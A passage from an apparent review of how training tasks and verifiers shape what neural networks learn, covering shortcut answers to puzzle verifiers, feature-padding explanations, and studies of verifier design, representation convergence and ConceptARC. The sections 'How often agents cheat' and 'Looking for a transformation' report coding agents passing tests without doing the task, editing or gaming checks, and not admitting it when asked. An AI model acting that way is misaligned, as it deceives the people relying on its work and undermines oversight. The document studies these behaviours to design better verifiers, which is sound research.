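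Some answers looked more like rules. For example, GPT-5 once answered that a train goes east if it has one of certain cars, which it listed by name. A verifier that only banned the names of trains would have accepted this answer, but renaming catches it because the cars get new names too.

Renaming can't catch an answer that lists the full set of properties of each eastbound train. Such a list would pass on both puzzles as long as no westbound train matched any of the descriptions. A designer could test for it with extra trains, but a genuine rule might also fail that test. In the two-train puzzle, for example, "has a red car" and "has no blue car" are equally good rules, but they give different answers for a train whose only car is green.

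### Which models listed names, and when

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. Together, the models produced 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. Without GPT-5 nano, a small model that accounts for 368 of them, there were still 4 shortcuts in the easier half and 128 in the harder half. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule 3% of the time and took the shortcut 74% of the time. Finding a rule takes more work as the puzzles get more complex, but listing names takes hardly any more.

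More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use some of the extra reasoning to find ways to exploit the verifier. But GPT-5 mini found real rules for about 800 puzzles at high effort, up from about 550 at low effort, so the extra reasoning produced roughly three times as many new rules as shortcuts.

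None of the models trained without RLVR produced any shortcuts. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Helff and colleagues had to assume how the closed models were trained, and because two of the three OLMo models, which are open and known to have had RLVR, also produced none. The third OLMo model, which had the same training for longer, produced 13.

A controlled experiment gives much better evidence about the cause. Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on the puzzles for about 500 steps, with the same settings except for the verifier. One copy was rewarded by the original check and the other by the check with new names. Throughout training, both checks were used to score both copies, on a scale up to 10.

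In the copy trained on the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original check's score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. Comparing the scores only at step 200 would have missed this gap. In the other copy, the scores stayed together throughout. So the loose check alone produced the shortcut, and renaming was enough to prevent it.

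The experiment used one run per verifier, a fairly small model and a single kind of puzzle. Helff and colleagues leave open whether larger models would develop the shortcut in the same way and whether the finding extends to other kinds of reasoning, such as mathematics.

### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a task on which it is possible to measure how far a verifier departs from what its designer wants, which nobody can do on most tasks. A model is given a situation in which an access policy, a list of rules, allowed or blocked an action by a software agent. It has to explain which features of the situation led to the decision. There are ten features and 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to compute the policy's decision in every one.

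A set of features is sufficient if their values settle the decision whatever the values of the others. The program, which they call an oracle, finds every sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped, and uses these sets to score the explanation:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

P, the precision, is the share of cited features that belong to at least one of these sets. R, the recall, is the largest share of any one set that the explanation covers. Explanations also lose points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. If three features determine the decision and the explanation cites exactly those, it scores 1. If it also cites five irrelevant features, P is 3/8, R is 1 and the score is about 0.55.

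Arunkumar and colleagues then made deliberately worse verifiers and measured each one's selection error, which is how often it preferred the explanation with the lower true score, counting ties as half. A verifier that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because faithful and unfaithful explanations usually stated the same decision.

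They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each verifier for 150 steps. Its true score was 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two scores, each comes from a separate run.

| What the verifier rewarded | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Right decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
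| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Exact score, but misreading 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |

The model learned almost nothing from the decision-only verifier. The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In 137 of the 150 steps, every answer got full marks, so none was above average.

The sufficiency verifier did more harm, although its selection error was less than half as large. An explanation that cites nearly every feature is almost certain to be sufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations with extra features. In one run, the number it cited rose from about 5 to between 8 and 9. In the other, the verifier's score on new policies was 0.940, when the true score was 0.667. A high selection error does the most damage when the model can easily produce the answers that the verifier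 overrates.

A verifier can also give wrong scores without harming training if it ranks the answers in roughly the right order. Arunkumar and colleagues deleted one rule from a verifier's copy of the policy. The verifier then scored the model's explanations 0.3 to 0.4 too low, but the model still reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840. A language-model judge was too generous at the start of training, and they expected the model to exploit it. But the judge's selection error was only 0.090, and the trained model reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact score.

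Designers can measure the selection error before training if they have some answers of known quality, but they shouldn't expect it to predict how much damage the error will do. In ten further runs with the sufficiency verifier, using different software and sometimes a different model, the model always ended with a lower score than the one trained on the exact score. The gap was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller gaps, and none accounted for them.

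### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose that a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻, both at random. The average reward for a right answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

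J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If both error rates are 40%, J is 0.2. The advantage of a right answer is then a fifth of what it would be without errors, but it is still positive, so training is slower and may still work. In one of the studies, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from about 76% to 72%. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed, so the outcome doesn't depend on J alone.

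Errors that depend on something the model can put in its answer are more dangerous. In an arithmetic experiment, the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Accepting a list of train names is this kind of error, since the list is accepted every time and any model can write one. Measuring the verifier's error rate on old answers may miss this error if none of those answers contain lists.

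A stricter verifier can cause the opposite problem by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of mathematically equivalent rewrites of the correct answer. A model trained with such a checker may learn the notation the checker accepts before it learns any mathematics.

### How often agents cheat

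Coding agents, language models that write and run software, often work with tests that they can read and sometimes edit. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents pass such tests without doing the task in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and told the models that the specification took priority. A solution that follows the specification fails these tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

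OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time, cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects and 54% in another. On a set of short, self-contained problems, it cheated on 2.9%. Honest work could not succeed on any of these tasks, so the rates probably overstate cheating on ordinary ones.

On another set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. On the software projects, letting agents stop and ask for a person lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A designer can therefore reduce cheating by letting models report that they could not complete a task, though the effect differs between models.

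More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
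|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the order of models with similar rates means little. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be due to chance.

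Cheating rates also depend on the task and on what counts as cheating. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in its cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), puts the rates at 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of 8,600 sessions of real coding work.

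It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that they cheated more on some benchmarks and less on another.

When agents work in teams, catching a cheat may not be enough to prevent more cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's submission. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents cheated afterwards. A designer who lets agents share their work should therefore not only refuse to reward cheats but also remove rejected ones from the shared record.

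These rates measure how trained models behave but don't identify which verifiers produced the behaviour. The controlled experiment with the trains is better evidence of a verifier's effect, because only the verifier differed.

### Looking for a transformation

The train puzzles suggest a rule for designing verifiers: find a change to the task that leaves the intended answer valid and makes the shortcut fail, then reward only answers that still pass after the change. Distinguishing inputs in the training data work in a similar way. If V(x, y) is 1 when answer y passes on task x, and T(x) is the changed task, the designer wants

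V(T(x), intended answer) = 1 and V(T(x), shortcut) = 0

For the trains, T renames everything, which is fair only because the names carry no information. If the trains were numbered in order of departure, and the direction depended on that order, a correct rule could fail the test after renaming. The model also has to answer before it sees the new names, and the designer should draw them at random each time, because a model could learn to list both the old names and the new ones if the replacements were fixed.

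A verifier for code can run tests the model has never seen. A program that follows the specification passes them, while one fitted to the visible tests usually fails. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but models then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored their performance but prevented only some of the cheating. A designer could show the model some tests and score it on others, but would still need the correct outputs for the hidden tests.

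A verifier may need more than one transformation. For the access policies, it can vary the features that the explanation leaves out and check whether the decision ever changes. This catches explanations that cite too little, but it is the same sufficiency check that led the model to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. To catch padding, the verifier also has to test whether each cited feature affects the decision, as the precision measure does.

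### Tasks with no known transformation

Gupta and Joshi found that checks of this kind are specific to one task and one loophole. Only seven studies in their survey had tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, and each covered just one task or a few models. For several important kinds of task, nobody has found a general transformation that separates the intended answer from its alternatives.

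Verifiers in formal mathematics can reward unintended answers even though they are exceptionally strict. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the person who posed the problem intended. If a mistranslation makes the statement trivial, a trivial proof passes. Renaming the variables doesn't help, because the statement is still mistranslated and the same proof still works.

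When a task's answer is a single number or a choice between options, a correct answer reached by bad reasoning is identical to one reached by good reasoning. Changing the task can separate the two only if the model answers again or submits its method.

For essays, medical advice and other open-ended work, the verifier is usually a language model that scores answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. The closest equivalent to renaming is rephrasing an answer, which changes its style but keeps its content. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a model on scores for its reasoning steps. When they rephrased its answers, 43% of the gain in its score disappeared. Rephrasing can therefore expose a reward for style, but the verifier may still accept a false claim after it is reworded.

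A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out what matters. In another study in the survey, a strong judge avoided the growing errors that a weaker judge made in applying the rubric. But judges comparing the answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Replacing the judge with a person doesn't fix the rubric, and people can be misled too.

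## Using harder and more varied tasks to narrow the possible solutions

The methods so far require the designer to know a shortcut, or at least to have inputs or transformations on which the shortcut fails. Another approach is to make the task so hard, or to add so many other tasks, that few solutions of any kind remain. A network of a given size can do an easy task in many ways but a hard one in only a few, so two networks that can both do the hard task are likely to resemble each other. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins made this argument in 2024 and called it contravariance, because the range of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder.

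*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to many tasks at once. A representation is the list of numbers a layer uses to describe an input. According to the paper's multitask scaling hypothesis, fewer representations are good enough for N tasks than for a smaller number of tasks, so networks that perform more tasks should develop more similar representations.

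A solution that works for ten tasks also works for any nine of them, so adding a task can never add solutions. But we can't infer from this how many solutions an extra task removes, or which ones. Suppose the network that sorts stars from moons also has to count the points of each star, and the number varies. Position doesn't help with counting, so the network has to learn something about shape, but it can still use position to tell stars from moons.

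### When two networks must match unit by unit

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, formalized contravariance as theorems about two networks, A and B, that do the same task. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, to it.

The theorems use two kinds of similarity. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if one linear formula turns A's sums into B's for every input. They are strongly aligned if each unit in A matches one unit in B, apart from a change of scale. Weak alignment seems much easier to achieve, because B can hold the same information in a mixed form. Suppose that A has two units and that B's two units hold the sum and the difference of A's values:

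| A before ReLU | B before ReLU | A after ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| −1, 1 | 0, −2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| −1, −1 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A linear formula gives B's values from A's before the ReLU, but not after it. B's first unit is then 0 when A's values are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a linear formula would also give 0 for (1, 1), where the unit's value is 2. If the next layers of the two networks are still weakly aligned, B cannot have mixed the units in this way, unless the next layer ignores them. Yamins and Nayebi proved in general that weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, for every unit that the task uses.

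A ReLU unit counts as used if its sum is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives it a weight other than zero. The difficulty of the task, m, is the smallest number of used units in that layer with which any network of the same design can get the loss below a chosen level. If the layer has d units, then

share of A's units that match a unit in B ≥ m/d

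With m = 80 and d = 100, at least 80 of the 100 units are guaranteed to match. With m = 5, only five are, and the other 95 can differ in any way.

Real networks are never exactly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also proved a version that allows for errors. The guaranteed share becomes

m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

where ω₁ and ω₂ are the typical errors of the linear formulas at the two layers, and ‖W‖ is the size of B's weights between them. The constant κ depends on the kind of network and on how close a match one asks for. Say that ‖W‖ is 2 and both errors are 0.1. If κ is 0.1, the guarantee falls from 80% to 71%, and if κ is 0.05, it falls to 44%. Yamins and Nayebi proved that a suitable κ exists but have not calculated it for any standard architecture, so for now nobody can work out the guarantee for a real network.

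### What the bound takes for granted

These theorems assume that the layers are already weakly aligned, which is much of what one would like to prove. A second pair of theorems assumes alignment only at the last layer. If the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no unit in a layer is redundant, this alignment spreads back through the earlier layers, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering. Zippering can fail for some special combinations of weights, but randomly chosen weights would almost never form one.

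Small errors at the last layer can grow with each step back to an earlier layer. Suppose the mismatch at the last layer is 0.05, each step back can triple it, every layer has 100 units, and a match must be at least 90% accurate. The theorem then guarantees matches for about 98% of the units one layer back, 80% two layers back, and none three layers back.

It's unclear how close trained networks come to being minimal. Yamins and Nayebi list this as something to test, along with whether training favours the special weights for which zippering fails, though they see no reason to expect that it does. They guess that m/d is often moderate or high in practice, on the indirect evidence that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests they use their extra units. They also cite experiments with recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the computations more alike across random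 seeds, even as the weights became more different.

A bigger problem for a designer is that m counts the units needed by the smallest solution to the task, whatever concept that solution uses. If five units are enough to tell stars from moons by position, m is at most 5, however many units it takes to recognise a shape. So a task with an easy shortcut counts as easy by this measure, even if the intended concept is very hard. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating m by narrowing a layer or removing units until performance drops. This is close to the audit by Dagaev and colleagues, who treated a very small network's success as a sign of a shortcut.

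A high m doesn't rule out shortcuts either. If the smallest network that solves the task uses a complicated shortcut, two minimal networks could match unit by unit even though neither has learned the intended concept.

### What an agent with many goals has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have learned a world model if it is good enough at a large enough set of multi-step goals. The world model here is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

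The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest one. On every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

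The proof recovers the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Take a robot and a door that opens with probability p when the robot pushes it. An experimenter who doesn't know p gives the robot a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in 10 pushes, or press a green button and then have the door open more than k times. If p is 0.7, the chances are:

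| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red |

The best possible robot switches from green to red at k = 7, so the experimenter estimates p as 7/10. The experimenter needs only the robot's choice of button to do this, without looking inside the robot or watching the door. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model.

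A worse robot gives a less precise answer. With δ = 0.5, it may take a bet whose chance of success is only half that of the better one, so it could switch anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8. In general, the error of the estimate p̂ is at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, with two subgoals for each push and one for the button. For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.20 with ten pushes and 0.02 with 1,000. So an agent that often fails must still have an accurate model of its environment, as long as it does no worse than this on very long goals.

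The guarantee is weak for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound for the same robot with 1,000 pushes is 0.0014, which is larger than p, so the robot may not have learned to distinguish a rare event from an impossible one. This matters for task design because shortcuts often fail only in rare situations.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

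The original proof also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed both this assumption and the assumption that the agent sees the whole state, and showed that far fewer goals are enough. For agents that choose at random, the result requires δ below 0.5 and the estimates are less accurate, but these agents must still learn about their environment.

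Nothing similar holds for agents that have only immediate goals. An agent that wants the door open on the next step should push if pushing works 70% of the time and pulling works 20% of the time, and it should also push if the figures are 99% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can narrow down any of the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even when it acts perfectly. So a designer who wants a world model has to train and test on goals that take several steps. The theorem doesn't apply to a network that only labels one picture at a time.

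### Information in behaviour and information in use

An experimenter can work out p from a robot's choices even if nothing inside the robot represents p. For example, a robot could choose buttons using an enormous table that lists the right button for every goal. The experimenter could recover p from its choices in the same way, but the table has no entry for p and the robot never uses p in a calculation.

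Richens and colleagues accept this limit. Their theorem proves that the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action given a goal and a history, encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. They add that a network's policy depends on its internal activity, so that activity must contain the information in some form. Of the three meanings of having learned a concept, this establishes that the network answers the bets correctly and part of the second meaning, that it carries the information. Probes and interventions are needed to test whether the network has a variable for p and whether it uses one. Training on many goals may well favour something more compact than a table, but the theorem does not prove this.

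The theorem also takes the description of the states as given. An agent can accurately predict the next state in those terms without having the concept a scientist would use to explain it, just as a person can predict planetary orbits without knowing about gravity.

An agent also learns less from additional goals than from changes to its environment. Suppose a lamp and a fan always switch on together. An agent can predict both and reach every goal without knowing whether the lamp's circuit controls the fan, and that knowledge matters only when someone removes the bulb. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't need this causal knowledge to reach goals within one environment. Earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt showed that agents do need it to adapt to a large enough range of changed environments. So adding goals to the old levels can't replace distinguishing inputs, such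 as levels with a moved coin.

### When the tasks themselves fix the concept

Under some conditions, enough tasks force a network to represent the quantities the designers had in mind. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) studied networks that receive a series of noisy observations of a hidden point with D coordinates. The observations can be distorted in complicated ways, as long as different points stay distinguishable. In each task, the network must decide which side of a boundary the point is on. If D is 2, the boundaries are straight lines.

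Consider a network that receives noisy observations of a point in D-dimensional space and must give the probability that the point lies on a particular side of each of several boundaries. If the network gives the correct probability for every boundary, it provably must encode an estimate of the point's coordinates, as long as there are at least D boundaries and they face in enough different directions. This is because each probability determines how far the estimate is from that boundary. For example, if the noise in each observation has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 observations has a standard deviation of 0.2. A network that gives an 84% chance that the first coordinate is above zero must then estimate that coordinate to be one standard deviation above zero, or 0.2. If it gives a 16% chance that the second coordinate is above zero, its estimate of that coordinate must be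 −0.2. In two dimensions, these two probabilities determine the whole estimate, (0.2, −0.2).

The proof depends on the noise because without it, the network would give every answer with 100% confidence, which shows which side of the boundary a point is on but not how far away it is. The questions also have to cover every coordinate, because a network trained on a thousand questions about only the first coordinate could ignore the second.

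Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers on such tasks, and both learned the coordinates. But the researchers had built those coordinates into the questions. For a concept like pneumonia, nobody knows which questions would cover it this way, or whether the boundaries would be even roughly straight.

### Seven tasks on one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the multitask scaling hypothesis in a case where the intended concept is known. The experiment's world is a map of 5,075 real cities. Small transformers never received the map, only a code for each city and the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle of cities, or whether two line segments between cities cross. A network that had learned the coordinates could use them for all seven.

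Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, and training on angles produced something like a curved sheet. A probe could still read the coordinates from most of these networks. Networks reached high accuracy on six of the seven tasks when trained on each one alone. They could not learn the seventh, about crossing lines, by itself, but they succeeded when Park combined it with any other task.

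Training each network on two or three tasks instead of one made the networks more alike. Park measured this with CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same items, and averaged it over pairs of networks that had no task in common. The average rose to about 0.85 in the later layers. The networks trained on one task were already accurate, so better performance doesn't explain the rise. In a network trained on all seven tasks, plotting the cities along the two directions in which they varied most produced something that resembled a map of the world.

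So far, this supports the hypothesis. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, together called Atlantis, and trained the seven-task network further on questions about them. If the network had unified its knowledge of each city, it should be able to learn where Atlantis is from one kind of question and then answer the others. Training on angles improved the network on all the other tasks, but after training on distances, it could use the new cities only for distances.

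Distance questions also did harm when Park combined them with other questions. Networks trained on distance and another kind of question did worse than networks trained on only the better of the two. Park then trained a probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate cities in Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the further training had included distances. Atlantis's location does not explain these errors, because a network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed its cities as well as any others.

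All seven tasks agree with the same map, so contradictory data can't explain the failure. Park suggests that training on distances stored the new cities in parts of the network that the other tasks don't use. The evidence is correlational. Training on distance alone had also produced the arrangement least like those from the other tasks. Park used one small architecture and makes no claim about large models. Still, a designer who teaches a trained network something new should test it on tasks other than the one used to teach it.

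### How far large networks converge

Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another.

Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the image model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the language model, then measured what fraction of those captions belonged to those pictures. Better language models agreed more with image models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. The researchers left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

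Such measurements can make unrelated representations look similar for two reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some scores rise when the networks have wider layers, even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so they would seem to converge even if their representations did not.

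The correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and to record the scores that this produces. If τ is a score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with τ = 0.4 becomes 0.17. Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models and calculated how closely each kind of similarity followed the ability of the language model:

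| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Which items are close together | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After the correction, the models' representations still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Their correction is less of a problem for the city experiment, which also used CKA. It might lower the figure of 0.85, but Park compared networks of one architecture, so differences in width and depth can't explain why the score rose with the number of tasks.

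Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the usual test has only 1,024 pictures, so a car's nearest neighbours may be the few other vehicles. In a collection of 15 million, the image model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in the small collection to 0.008 in the large one.

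Finding the same ten items among millions is a much stricter test, so some drop in agreement is expected. But agreement between models of the same kind persisted under the same conditions. Agreement between image and language models also persisted when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. The models seem to share broad categories, such as cars and dogs, but to organise the items within each category differently.

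### Converging on the wrong concept

Even if all the networks trained on a task converge on the same solution, that solution could be a shortcut. For example, the networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained nearly always classified coloured shapes by colour, whatever their architecture. If the designer had wanted them to learn shape, they would all have learned the wrong feature.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the same objection to the Platonic hypothesis, that similarity between representations doesn't establish what they represent. Networks may be alike because they all learned the same spurious correlation. Huh and colleagues partly concede this, since they expect convergence on reality only for systems that do well at many tasks. They write that shortcuts "detached from reality" may work better for a special purpose.

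Making a task more detailed can help narrow the possible solutions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that networks that are similar with respect to a detailed task are also similar with respect to any coarser task derived from it. For example, two networks that agree in this sense about dog breeds also agree about which dogs are terriers, but agreement about terriers implies much less about breeds. The networks can still differ in anything the task doesn't test. And if the photographs of each breed have a typical background, both networks may be using the background to identify the breed.

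So the choice of extra tasks matters more than their number. Ideally, they all need the intended concept and no shortcut works for more than one of them. To extend the earlier argument with invented numbers, suppose that analysing shape takes 150 units of a network's resources and a typical shortcut takes 50. For a single task, the shortcut takes fewer. If each of four tasks has a different shortcut, the shortcuts take 200 units in total, while a single analysis of shape that serves all four still takes 150. If one shortcut works for all four tasks, it still takes only 50, and adding more tasks of the same kind changes nothing. For the X-rays, a designer could ask the network to outline the infected part of the lung as well as name the disease, since the metal token doesn't help to draw the outline.

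A designer can also train several networks with different random seeds and compare their answers on scans from a new hospital, even without knowing the right diagnoses. If two networks disagree about a scan, at least one of them is wrong, and the task may allow more than one solution. If they agree, they may have learned to judge the lungs, or they may all be relying on the same token.

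## Testing from behaviour whether the concept was learned

A tester can check whether networks that agree about new scans rely on the lungs or the token by showing them scans in which the two indicate different diagnoses, such as a scan of a healthy patient from a hospital that mostly treats pneumonia. The tester can do the same for every rival rule on the designer's list, using inputs for which that rule and the concept give different answers.

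The wrong answers are worth recording, as well as their number. If the network diagnoses pneumonia in nearly every healthy patient whose scan shows that token, it is following the token. If its mistakes don't match those that any of the rival rules would produce, it may be using the concept badly or following a rule that isn't on the list. These conclusions assume that the network doesn't recognise that it is being tested and answer differently as a result.

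### How many inputs a test needs

A tester can't pick distinguishing inputs for a rival that nobody has thought of. The best alternative is to use many varied inputs and hope that some of them turn out to be distinguishing. The earlier formula (1 − δ)ⁿ, for the chance that n inputs include no distinguishing ones, is also the chance that a wrong rule passes every test. For a rule that is right on 80% of inputs, δ is 0.2:

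| Number of tests | Rule right on 80% of inputs | Right on 95% | Right on 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | almost 0 | 8% | 61% |

To bring this probability below 5%, the tester needs 14 inputs for the first rule, 59 for the second and 299 for the third.

How much a pass proves also depends on how likely the wrong rule was before testing. Suppose the tester thought the 80% rule and the concept equally likely, and a network using the concept never makes a mistake. After three passes, the wrong rule still has a 34% probability (0.51/(1 + 0.51)). After ten passes, its probability is 10%.

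The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but often they aren't. For example, a network that counts white pixels will pass every test that moves the stars and moons but keeps their usual sizes, so ten such tests are no better than one at catching it. A network that has learned the concept can also make mistakes. If it gets one input in twenty wrong, it has only about a 60% chance of getting ten out of ten right, so a tester who requires a perfect score will reject some networks that have learned the concept.

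### From one test input to ten

François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, 2019) is a set of puzzles that test abstract reasoning. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell pointed out in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) that nearly all the published tasks have only one test input, which a solver could get right without inferring the intended rule.

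Their own benchmark, ConceptARC, covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten tasks for each concept and three test inputs for each task. Later papers often call the 480 test inputs 480 tasks. The tasks for a concept differ a good deal, so a trick that works for one is unlikely to work for the others. For sameness, one task is to keep only the objects with the same shape, another is to keep lines that run in the same direction, and a third is to copy both halves of a grid if they are identical and only the left half if they aren't.

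Three test inputs are still few for any single rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates such tasks and used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 new tasks with ten test inputs each. They tested eight open-weight language models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test inputs. It solved at least one input in 93.21% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23.17%.

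In 70% of the tasks, the model got some inputs right and others wrong, so the result of a one-input test would have depended on which input the tester chose. Only a little over a third of the model's correct grids came from tasks that it solved completely. Random errors spread evenly over all the tasks can't explain this, because if every grid had the same 63% chance of being right, the model would have solved all ten inputs in only about 1% of tasks. It seems to have learned some rules well and others only in part.

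Some of the failures could still have occurred because a model had the right rule but applied it wrongly, or because the task was flawed. Mondorf and colleagues checked every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. They also found that in 68.88% of tasks, all ten inputs were solved by at least one model. That is well above the best model's score, but nearly a third of the tasks lack this confirmation.

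Another of their experiments suggests why partial rules are common. They trained a network with only 18 million weights directly on the three example pairs of every task, and it solved all ten test inputs in 2% of tasks. With 24 example pairs per task, it solved all ten in 58.3%. Several rules probably fit the three pairs, and the extra pairs ruled many of them out. The language models also received three pairs, but they had already been trained on other data.

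### Right answers from unintended rules

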